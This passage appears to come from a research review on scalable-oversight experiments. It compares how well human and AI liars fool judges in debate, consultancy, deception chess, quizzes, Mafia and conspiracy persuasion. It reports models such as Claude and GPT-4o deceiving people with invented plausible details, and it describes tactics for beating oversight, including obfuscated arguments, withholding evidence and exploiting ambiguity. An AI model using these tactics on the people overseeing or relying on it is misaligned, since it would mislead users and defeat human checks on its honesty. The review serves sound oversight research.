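This rule favours caution. Suppose a cautious lie always leaves the judge with 20% confidence in the false answer, while a bolder one produces 90% confidence half the time and 2% the other half. The cautious lie never wins, but its average score of −2.3 is better than the bolder lie's −2.9, even though the bolder lie wins half the debates. Debaters who took the leaderboard seriously therefore had some reason to avoid all-or-nothing lies, even when these would have fooled more judges. It is unknown how many of them reasoned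 this way.

The format also made lying harder because both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, partly so that the dishonest debater would have to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest debater's.

The table gives the results for human debaters and for GPT-4, with human judges throughout.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | False answers accepted |
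|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 16% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 13% |

Every debate has one liar, so the share of false answers accepted equals the share of debates the judge got wrong. In consultancy, where half the answers are false, judges were right 74% of the time overall and accepted 40% of the lies, which implies that they accepted about 88% of the true answers.

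People from the same group, arguing about similar stories, therefore succeeded with 40% of their lies when they were alone with the judge and 16% when an opponent could answer them. The 40% comes from only about 48 sessions, so chance could easily have moved it seven points in either direction. The difference in overall accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant, and remained significant when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. But they added consultancy only in June, after the participants had practised debating for months, so both the consultants and their judges were still learning that format.

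### How the consultants won

Notes from the group's review sessions describe some of the consultants' methods. When a judge asked for evidence supporting the other answer, a dishonest consultant could say that the story contained none. A judge who can't read the story can't easily disprove this, so the claim is much like the uncheckable details that self-described good liars say they prefer. Seeming cooperative also helped, especially once the judge became suspicious.

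Judges developed their own methods for testing the consultant. They asked the consultant to extend particular quotations, or to quote from parts of the story that had not come up yet. They also made up an account in which the other answer was right and challenged the consultant to disprove it. These methods sometimes exposed the lie, but they took time. Consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates.

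Judges also had a score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave both answers 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure human consultants left them worse off than if they had never spoken. Confident mistakes lose many points under this rule (giving the right answer 5% loses 4.3), and judges were overconfident. Even in debates, those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

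Michael and colleagues then reviewed the human sessions in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about two dozen in each format, and labelled what had gone wrong. A session could have several labels. The most common labels are listed below.

| What went wrong | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
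| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Liar played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other debater | 0% | 21% |

In consultancy, the main problem was that the liar withheld evidence. In debate, most of the common problems were mistakes by the judge or the honest debater. Michael and colleagues therefore expect greater skill to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

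That seems right for consultancy. The table doesn't show whether it also holds for debate, because it covers only the sessions that the liar won. It leaves out the 130 or so debates in which missing a better argument could have mattered, and it has no row for that mistake. The judges also began without firm opinions about the stories, so a liar couldn't exploit a prejudice as one might on a political question.

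### In 2023, the model was the weaker liar

When GPT-4 lied as a consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, about a third as often as people did. Judges were therefore right 87% of the time when it lied, but only 74% of the time when it told the truth.

Judges could often tell that GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer by catching it in a badly executed lie or getting it to make a good case for the other answer. They had no comparable way to confirm that it was honest, so they stayed suspicious even when it was. GPT-4 also used evidence poorly. Human consultants supplied about 400 characters of new quotation in each round, and GPT-4 about 170. About a quarter of what it quoted in consultancies repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for people.

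The overall accuracies don't show this difference. Judges were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 as the consultant and 74% with people. GPT-4 was easier to supervise in the sense that it lied badly. But its weakness as an honest debater probably lowered accuracy in debate, where judges were right 78% of the time with GPT-4 and 84% with people, although that gap wasn't significant.

Michael and colleagues treat GPT-4 and the human debaters as two levels of skill, and infer that accuracy in debate rises with skill. This inference is tentative because there are only two levels, and they differ in more than skill. GPT-4 was trained for honesty, which probably hurts its lies more than its true arguments. A human debater equally practised at both differs from GPT-4 in this respect, as does a model trained to win.

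### Physics questions with no text to quote

An honest debater who has read a story can usually find a sentence in it that refutes a lie about it, but in physics there may be no such sentence. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, mostly about short physics problems with counterintuitive answers. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that the debaters knew more physics than the judges, who were online workers with little knowledge of it.

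The debaters included the researchers themselves and contractors who worked with them. They wanted to find out whether the debate rules could be beaten, so a win for the dishonest side was useful. Whenever that side found a reliable trick, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. Few other oversight experiments have given liars so much freedom to look for weaknesses.

At first, debaters exchanged free text, and liars won by evading questions or steering attention away from the weak part of their case. The researchers then made each round focus on a single disputed claim, and liars turned to exploiting ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside it, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. Each part seemed right to a judge who looked at it on its own. The remedy was to let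 the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the argument was written, before the debater knew which part would be disputed. AI models can be copied this way, but human debaters can only imitate the procedure.

The researchers found no remedy for the last problem, which Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a serious error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge why.

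Similarly, an auditor may know that a company's total is wrong because it doesn't match the bank balance, but not know which of the 300 entries are false. If three are false, checking ten at random will miss all three about 90% of the time. Someone watching the audit then sees ten correct entries and hears the auditor insist that the accounts are wrong. They would see and hear the same thing if the accounts were honest and the auditor was lying.

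Judges in the physics debates couldn't reject an argument just for being long and complicated, because honest arguments often were too. An expert may know the answer through experience or a shortcut, and justifying it to a layperson can take dozens of steps. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a long, complicated argument for every physics question they were studying.

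They give no success rate, though, and Barnes told Filan that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the problem. The team had written and reviewed a number of these arguments, and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. Barnes thought she might notice something suspicious in an argument about mechanics, but not in one about quantum physics, where she didn't know what a reasonable argument looks like.

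A larger test would have needed more people who could lie this well. Barnes appealed for volunteers to play the dishonest side who knew physics well, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. She was willing to consider prizes for dishonest wins if the first volunteers found nothing. People training as honest debaters were offered $30 an hour for at least five hours a week over two months or more. If the recruitment had gone as advertised, trained and paid honest debaters would have faced less prepared volunteers.

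Michael and colleagues saw little of the obfuscated arguments problem in their own debates. Their judges could ask questions, and their debaters could settle many disputes, such as what a character did, by quoting the story. In a debate about melting ice, the opponent has to work out why a false claim is wrong and explain it.

### Liars as chess advisers

In a game called deception chess, a weak player takes advice from stronger ones, some of whom want the player to lose. The game is meant to resemble the situation of a person who relies on expert AI systems without knowing which to trust. *Deception Chess*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a game with one honest adviser and two liars. The player was rated perhaps 800 or 900, the advisers up to about 1,600, and the opponent was a computer program rated between the player and the strongest advisers. The liars were volunteers with no reward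 beyond the game itself. Over about two and a half hours, all three advisers discussed each move with the player in a group chat.

The player won, but gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to give good advice at first and betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed before he could. At one point, when all three advisers seemed to favour the same queen move, he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, to earn trust and weaken the player's position. Later analysis showed that the danger was real and that his warning had saved the player from a possibly decisive mistake, which the honest adviser had strongly supported.

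In a second game, the player was a beginner who struggled with the notation and was short of time. A liar urged him to capture a rook, and the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. He captured it, lost his queen and soon lost the game. Afterwards he said he had been sure the honest adviser was lying.

The first player trusted a liar but still won, because he judged the moves rather than the people who suggested them and was good enough at chess for that to work. The second player, a beginner, identified a liar but lost. He couldn't tell a good move from a bad one, so knowing who was lying didn't protect him when he had to move quickly. Two games prove very little, but they illustrate why seeming honest and making a false answer win are different skills.

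### Errors planted without an argument

Some oversight experiments use a simpler kind of lie, in which someone plants an error in a piece of work and nobody defends it afterwards. The researchers then see whether a reviewer finds it. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write deliberately misleading summaries of texts. Criticism written by a language model helped other people find the flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They used these examples to train a model that criticises code.

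The advantage of a planted error is that the researchers know what it is and where it is. They would first have to find a natural error, and any that nobody noticed would be missing from the data. The data on Wikipedia hoaxes likewise left out any that nobody caught.

It is less clear whether planted errors resemble natural ones. A person who plants a bug usually changes one place in otherwise sound code, so a single comment can identify it. A model that has misunderstood the task may write code that does the wrong thing even though every line is reasonable. People also plant errors they expect reviewers to miss, whereas a natural error is one the model didn't notice when it wrote the code, and a similar model reviewing that code may miss it too. Planted errors could therefore be easier for a model to catch than its own.

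The methods in both studies also worked on natural errors, which is somewhat reassuring. Saunders and colleagues found that the model's criticism helped with flaws that nobody had planted. McAleese and colleagues report that on code with ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the trained model's criticism to that of human reviewers 63% of the time. Planted errors are therefore similar enough to natural ones to be useful in training, but a reviewer's success rate on planted errors may still be a poor estimate of the rate on natural ones.

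Neither kind of error necessarily resembles one that a capable model makes on purpose. Such a model could choose errors that fit the rest of the code and that reviewers tend to miss, and it could defend them when questioned, so a programmer who inserts a bug and moves on to the next task is a poor substitute for it.

### Too weak, or strong enough?

A human liar who fools a judge shows that the judge can be fooled, whether or not a better liar exists. But a human liar may fail either because the lie was hopeless or because that person told it badly, so the results in which judges did poorly are more reliable than those in which they did well.

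That makes the consultancy result the most solid of these findings. Students who were new to acting as consultants, and had only a ranking to gain, got judges to accept 40% of their false answers. A more skilled adviser might do better, but this result is enough to show that a judge who relies on a single unreliable expert can often be misled. Parrish and colleagues' finding that written arguments did not help readers is solid for the same reason.

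The 84% accuracy in debate is more open to the objection that the liars were too weak. Raters could imagine better false rebuttals than the ones freelancers wrote, the leaderboard in the later study discouraged bold lies, and nobody searched systematically for the best lie about a story. But the debaters weren't weak liars in general, since people from the same group did well as consultants. They lacked either the skill to defend a falsehood against an informed reply or a falsehood that could be defended against one.

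If the lies were impossible to defend, debate works on this kind of question and would keep working against better liars, but if the liars merely lacked skill, a better one would lower the figure. The physics debates offer some support for the second explanation, because people who kept looking for a way to win eventually found one that their opponents couldn't answer. However, they had no text to settle disputes, and there is no sign that the same approach would work on a short story.

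To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need more skilled liars to argue about the same stories against equally skilled honest opponents. Michael and colleagues thought this might become practical only once AI systems could debate well, and later experiments did use models as the liars.

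## People and AI models compared as deceivers

In the 2023 consultancies, GPT-4 was worse at lying than the students. Researchers have since given people and newer models the same tasks, usually with many more participants. In most of these experiments, the target hears only one side, as in consultancy.

### A quiz with an unreliable partner

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans online. Of these, 354 served as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question with a human persuader in a text chat, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner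 might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", a people who never existed, had no written language. A third group asked about the near future, for example whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Persuaders saw the right answer to the first two kinds of question and the recent trend for the third. Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most persuasive people earned another £10, as did the most accurate quiz takers.

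Quiz takers accepted the wrong answer 35.4% of the time when a person argued for it and 45.7% of the time when Claude did. They accepted the right answer 85.1% of the time when a person argued for it and 88.6% when Claude did. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The last column averages the two before it, which gives the figure that a study with equal numbers of true and false arguments would report.

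| Partner | Accuracy when partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when partner argued for the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

People who worked alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so deception doesn't account for every wrong answer. Human liars lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and Claude lowered it by 15.1, about twice as much. But Claude also argued better for the truth, so average accuracy across honest and deceptive arguments differed by only a point and a half between the two. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that it hardly mattered whether a person or Claude did the lying.

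(The acceptance and accuracy figures don't quite match because of the questions about the future. On those, persuaders were expected to argue for the answer that fitted the recent trend when telling the truth, and against it when lying. An answer counted as accepted if it matched the side the persuader was expected to take, and as accurate if it matched what later happened. Without those questions, quiz takers accepted 28.2% of people's lies and 40.0% of Claude's, so the gap is slightly wider.)

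The chats suggest that knowledge was part of Claude's advantage. Asked whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, a human liar replied that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude named a real ship, the *Endeavour*, and said people confuse it with the *Beagle* because Darwin wrote about beagles. On another question, Claude had to maintain that "Luther" was Martin Luther's first name. When the quiz taker asked for documents, it cited the registry of the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt, where he had supposedly enrolled as "Brother Luther". Few people could produce that detail in a two-minute chat, and the rules forbade them to search the web. A comparison with human liars who knew the subject would be fairer.

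Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, in roughly the same number of messages. Liu and colleagues tested whether length or four other features of the writing explained Claude's success. When they considered all five together, only the use of absolute words such as "completely" and "definitely" still explained part of the advantage. They caution that the real cause may be something they didn't measure that goes along with such words.

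A follow-up with 559 new participants used DeepSeek v3 in place of Claude. Liu and colleagues recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the people in the first experiment, on the two kinds of question used in both experiments. Quiz takers accepted 34.7% of DeepSeek's lies and 28.2% of people's. They accepted 91.9% of its true answers and 89.8% of people's, which was not a significant difference. Because the participants came from separate samples, this is weaker evidence than the first experiment, but it suggests that the advantage in lying isn't limited to one model.

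### Judges who learned to distrust the model

Claude's advantage over people shrank as the quiz went on, though people were no more persuasive at the end than at the start, and no less. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a person's, and this lead fell by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead over people started at about seven points and fell by 0.8 points per question.

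Quiz takers accepted fewer of the models' answers as the quiz went on, almost entirely because they accepted fewer of the lies. Acceptance of Claude's lies fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, while acceptance of its true answers did not fall significantly. If the decline was steady, quiz takers accepted about 53% of Claude's lies on the first question and 39% on the tenth. They accepted about 35% of people's lies throughout.

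Liu and colleagues think that quiz takers noticed the model being confidently wrong. To test this, they looked for moments when someone stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a moment, quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. With human persuaders, the figure fell only from 60.0% to 59.1%. The drop with Claude is therefore unlikely to be mainly because people who resist a lie are harder to persuade in general.

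Knowing that the partner was an AI doesn't seem to be the reason either. At the end of the quiz, 91% of those who had talked to Claude correctly guessed it was an AI. About half of those who had talked to a person also guessed AI, and they followed the advice as often as those who guessed human. That comparison involves only a few hundred people, so it could have missed a small effect. Another possible reason is that the models sounded the same every time. Another model, asked to count repeated phrases and arguments, found 5.3 per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for people.

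This matters for oversight studies because their judges often meet the same adversary many times. An experiment in which each judge hears a model lie only once would overstate how well the model deceives someone who works with it regularly. But the quiz takers did not learn the right answers until afterwards, so they could only notice lies about things they already knew. A judge who can't read the story or follow the physics would have less to learn from.

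### Hiding in a game of Mafia

The quiz mainly tested whether a liar could make a false answer convincing. Kao, Vats and Davis used the party game Mafia to test the other ability, not looking like a liar. A few players secretly belong to the mafia. Each day the players talk and vote to expel someone, and each night the mafia removes one innocent player. The mafia wins once it makes up half of the remaining players.

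In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia by text, with two copies in the mafia each time. They compared these with 28 games that online workers had played for an earlier study. GPT-4-Turbo then read each game's transcript, with the players' roles removed, and named two suspects. It named at least one mafia member in 58.6% of the human games and 52.3% of the GPT-4o games, and named both in 12.6% and 8.1%, respectively.

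Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do, but the figures are too uncertain to support this. The researchers got 198 transcripts from 63 games by cutting each game off after the first day, the second day and so on, and counting every version. Even if all 198 were independent, the 6.3-point difference in detection rates would be smaller than its standard error of about seven points. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, which makes guessing easier. Two random guesses would catch at least one culprit in 40.3% of the human games and 37.8% of the GPT-4o games, so the detector beat chance by 18 points with people and 14 with GPT-4o. After the fourth day, the detector did better against GPT-4o, with a detection rate of 78% compared with 62.5% for people, but only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long.

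The transcripts also differ greatly in length. People wrote about six words per message, while GPT-4o wrote about 110 and sent nearly four times as many messages. The detector therefore had about 430 words to read from a typical human game and almost 30,000 from a model game. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not overwhelm the detector, since it did better when it had more days to read. But later days also bring more votes and night killings, which the detector used as evidence, so it might have improved despite the length.

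A more basic problem is that nobody measured whether the other players believed the lies. The mafia players in the model games had to blend in with eight copies of themselves, which is presumably easier than blending in with eight strangers. GPT-4-Turbo may also be better or worse than a human reader at recognising GPT-4o's lies. A better test would mix people and models in the same games and count how often the other players vote out each kind of player.

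### What earlier models wrote

Researchers were comparing people and models as writers of falsehoods before models could converse well. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed people true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3's true tweets were easier to understand than people's, and its false ones were more convincing. The second difference was small. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the study's 697 respondents scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. The Twitter users had not been competing to fool anyone in an experiment, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well people can lie when they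 try.

Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write short pieces of propaganda for an experiment with 4,116 people. They found that it could produce persuasive text with little effort. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined that study, the quiz and five others. Across 17,422 participants, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

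The average of zero probably hides real differences in both directions, because about three-quarters of the variation between the results was more than chance would produce. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message rather than having a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that models perform about half a standard deviation better relative to people in conversation than in single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few to separate the effects of format, topic and model reliably. Apart from the quiz, the studies measured attitudes, intentions or opinions of a message, so the average mostly concerns persuasion on matters with no correct answer.

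### Do false claims help?

A persuader who may lie has more arguments to choose from than one who may not, which should be an advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about political issues. They tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but this also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. Training a model to be more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

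This could mean that false claims persuade people, or that a model which makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, because one model, Llama 3.1 405B, was no more persuasive when they told it to make up information. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is hardly enough to show how persuasive the model would be if it made up claims on a large scale.

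Conspiracy theories provide a harder test, because most of the evidence is against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. A model then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version changed belief by about as much as this one in each direction. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did.

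Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. In 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it used true but suggestive facts without their context. The freelancers who defended wrong answers with genuine quotations used much the same method.

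Three newer models were more effective. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points (41% of its claims were false), Grok 4 by 20.9 (82%) and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 (89%). The model with the smallest share of false claims therefore raised belief the most. With only three models this may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a convincing case for a falsehood need not contain many false claims. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points when it was told to raise it.

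These experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether a person could have done as well. The effect was also fragile. After the first experiment, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o had argued for it, and 10% sure after the correction. A judge in a debate also hears a rebuttal, but isn't told which side is lying.

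### Are online workers a fair test?

The people in the quiz were ordinary online workers who typed 14 words per question, which is typical of such studies. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders wrote messages of 14 to 18 words on average, and the target chose the persuader's preferred proposal, out of three, 34% to 37% of the time. Outperforming people who put in so little effort is weaker evidence of a model's ability to deceive than outperforming skilled deceivers would be.

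Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore looked for more skilled people to compare with AI. They ran a tournament in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited professional fundraisers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

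The table shows how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, each group moved people's opinions on British policy issues, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
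| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat every human group. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly reports that models wrote slightly more effective appeals to donate to charity than human writers did, even those with academic training in behavioural science.

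But random online workers are a poor measure of what people can do, since the elite debaters had nearly twice their effect. Talent may not be the only reason. The tournament's best workers also had about three hours of practice, earned twice the hourly pay and could win much larger bonuses. The cause hardly matters to researchers who need a strong human adversary, because they can select skilled people, give them practice and pay them more.

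In the quiz, human liars lowered accuracy by about half as much as Claude did. If skilled liars outdid online workers there by the same factor as the elite debaters did on policy, they would have lowered accuracy by about 14 points, close to Claude's 15. This is only a rough guess, because skill at arguing about policy may not carry over to lying about quiz questions. Still, the quiz is stronger evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could outdo a casual liar than that it could outdo a skilled one.

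This is even weaker evidence about the people who lied in the main oversight studies. They were selected freelancers and university debaters, some of whom practised for months. In skill, they probably fall somewhere between the online workers and the world champions.

### Equal length and equal speed

Against the elite debaters, the models wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues roughly matched the models' message length and reply time to the debaters'. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way.

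The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The absolute words that seemed to help Claude in the quiz can't explain the result here, since the models used fewer of them than people did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

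The models' advantage on policy questions therefore seems to come from producing more material in the time available. Oversight studies usually remove that advantage. The university debaters, for example, wrote under a length limit and gained nothing by being fast. Under those rules, replacing a good human liar with a model won't necessarily make the lies more convincing, unless the model finds better lies.

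People might even gain from the slower format, in which someone defending a false answer about a short story can reread the story, look for quotations that seem to support the answer, and rewrite the argument before the judge sees it. The debaters in the policy experiments had to write each message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. The condition that slowed the models down gave the debaters no extra time.

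## How weak liars change the measured accuracy

A few simple formulas give a rough idea of how far judge accuracy would move if the liars had been better. In consultancy, let $h$ be the share of true answers that the judge accepts and $s$ the deception success rate. If half the assigned answers are false, judge accuracy is

$$A = \frac{h + (1 - s)}{2}$$

With human consultants, Michael and colleagues measured $A$ = 74% and $s$ = 40%, so $h$ is about 88%. If better liars had persuaded judges to accept 60% of the false answers, and the honest consultants had done as well as before, accuracy would have been 64%. Each ten-point rise in the deception success rate lowers accuracy by five points, because only half the sessions contain a lie. Inflation in consultancy is therefore half the difference between the success rate of the liars who took part and that of the stronger liars who might have.

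This calculation holds $h$ fixed, but a judge who meets better liars may become more suspicious of everyone. Rewriting the formula shows when that matters:

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - s}{2}$$

If suspicion lowers $h$ and $s$ by the same amount, accuracy stays the same. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges accepted 74% of true answers and 13% of false ones. This gap of 61 points, compared with 48 for human consultants, is why GPT-4's consultancies had higher accuracy even though judges believed it less often when it was honest. If judges accepted 88% of true answers, as they did with human consultants, but only 13% of false ones, accuracy would be 87.5%, over 13 points higher than with human consultants. But it may be that no real consultant would produce that combination, since the suspicion that helped judges catch GPT-4's lies probably also made them doubt its true answers.

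### What an average can hide

In the quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, accuracy was 7.3 points lower when Claude told the lies than when people did. Claude also gave better honest advice, so average accuracy was almost the same (68.8% with Claude, 70.2% with people). If people had given the honest advice and Claude had told the lies, the average would have been about 66.6%. By that measure, using human liars inflated accuracy by 3.6 points, more than twice the 1.4-point difference between the two averages. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the honest and dishonest halves separately, or by changing the liars while keeping the same honest advisers.

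Giving the two halves equal weight is also a choice. If a persuader lies on a share $q$ of the questions, accuracy is

$$A(q) = (1 - q)\,A_{\text{honest}} + q\,A_{\text{dishonest}}$$

The table applies this to the quiz.

| Share of questions with a lie | Accuracy with a person | Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| 50% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 64.0% | 57.8% |

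On these figures, Claude is the more useful partner if it lies on fewer than about 38% of the questions. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, so they would do better without Claude if it lied on more than about 45%. They would do better without DeepSeek v3 if it lied on more than about 32%. DeepSeek v3 argued about a partly different set of questions, on which people were right 83.6% of the time when it was honest, 57.8% when it lied and 75.3% when they worked alone.

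The calculation probably makes an adviser who rarely lies look safer than it is. People who usually got good advice would have reason to trust the adviser more, so they might accept a larger share of its lies than the quiz takers did.

### Skill on both sides of a debate

Debate accuracy depends on two people's skill at once. One way to model this is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + h' - d')}}$$

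Here $a$ is the advantage of defending the truth, $h'$ is the honest debater's skill, and $d'$ is the dishonest debater's skill. This is the Elo formula from chess, with one unit here equal to about 174 Elo points. When $a + h' - d'$ is zero, the judge is right half the time. It has to be 1.66 for the judge to be right 84% of the time, as in the debates between people.

We can't tell from the 84% accuracy how much of that 1.66 comes from the truth and how much from a difference in skill. If both sides argued equally well, all of it is the advantage of truth, $a$. If the liars lagged behind the honest debaters by 0.5, $a$ is only 1.16, and accuracy with evenly matched debaters would have been 76%. If they lagged by 1.0, it would have been 66%. If they lagged by 1.66, truth gave no advantage, and the judges scored above 50% only because the liars were less skilled.

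Differences of this size between liars are not unusual. In the quiz, people got 35.4% of their false answers accepted and Claude got 45.7%, a difference of 0.43 on the same scale. In the 2023 consultancies, the difference between GPT-4's 13% and people's 40% is 1.5. But nobody has measured how far the university debaters fell short of the best possible liar. Both comparisons also come from sessions without an opponent, where extra skill may help a liar more.

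The same improvement in lying also lowers accuracy by different amounts, depending on how high the accuracy was to begin with. An improvement of half a unit would lower an accuracy of 95% to 92%, but an accuracy of 60% to 48%. So a researcher can't subtract the percentage-point inflation measured in one study from the result of another.

### When the honest side is weak

A poor honest debater makes the judge appear less accurate. The observed accuracy was 84%, and the next table shows what it would have been if each side had corrected its shortfall.

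| Honest debaters' shortfall | Liars' shortfall: none | Liars' shortfall: 0.5 | Liars' shortfall: 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 90% | 84% |

Along the diagonal the two errors cancel out. Above it, the study overstated the judge's accuracy, and below it, the study understated it.

Better honest debaters could have raised accuracy in these debates to roughly 91% at most. Judges got about 24 of the 154 debates wrong, and in 46% of those, or about 11, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Reaching 91% would have required better debaters to win all 11. Accuracy could hardly have gone much higher, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the questions.

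No similar count exists for the liars. If they could have won eleven of the roughly 130 debates that the judge got right (about one in twelve) by telling better lies, that would cancel the gain from better honest debaters. The measured accuracy could therefore be too high or too low.

The formula also assumes that the advantage of arguing for the truth, $a$, stays the same as the debaters improve. But $a$ may grow with skill when an honest debater can find a decisive quotation, as Michael and colleagues expect. It may shrink with skill when a liar can obfuscate, as in the physics debates at OpenAI.

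### Why a comparison can survive

If the same weak liars take part in debate and in consultancy, they inflate the measured accuracy of both, so the difference between the two accuracies may be more reliable than either one alone. The next table starts from the human results and adds skill, either to the liars alone or equally to the liars and the honest debaters and consultants. For consultancy, it applies the same units to the chance that the judge accepts an answer. For example, half a unit raises the deception success rate from 40% to 52%.

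| Skill added | Debate, liars only | Consultancy, liars only | Debate, both sides | Consultancy, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 74% | 84% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 68% | 84% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 62% | 84% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 57% | 84% | 61% |

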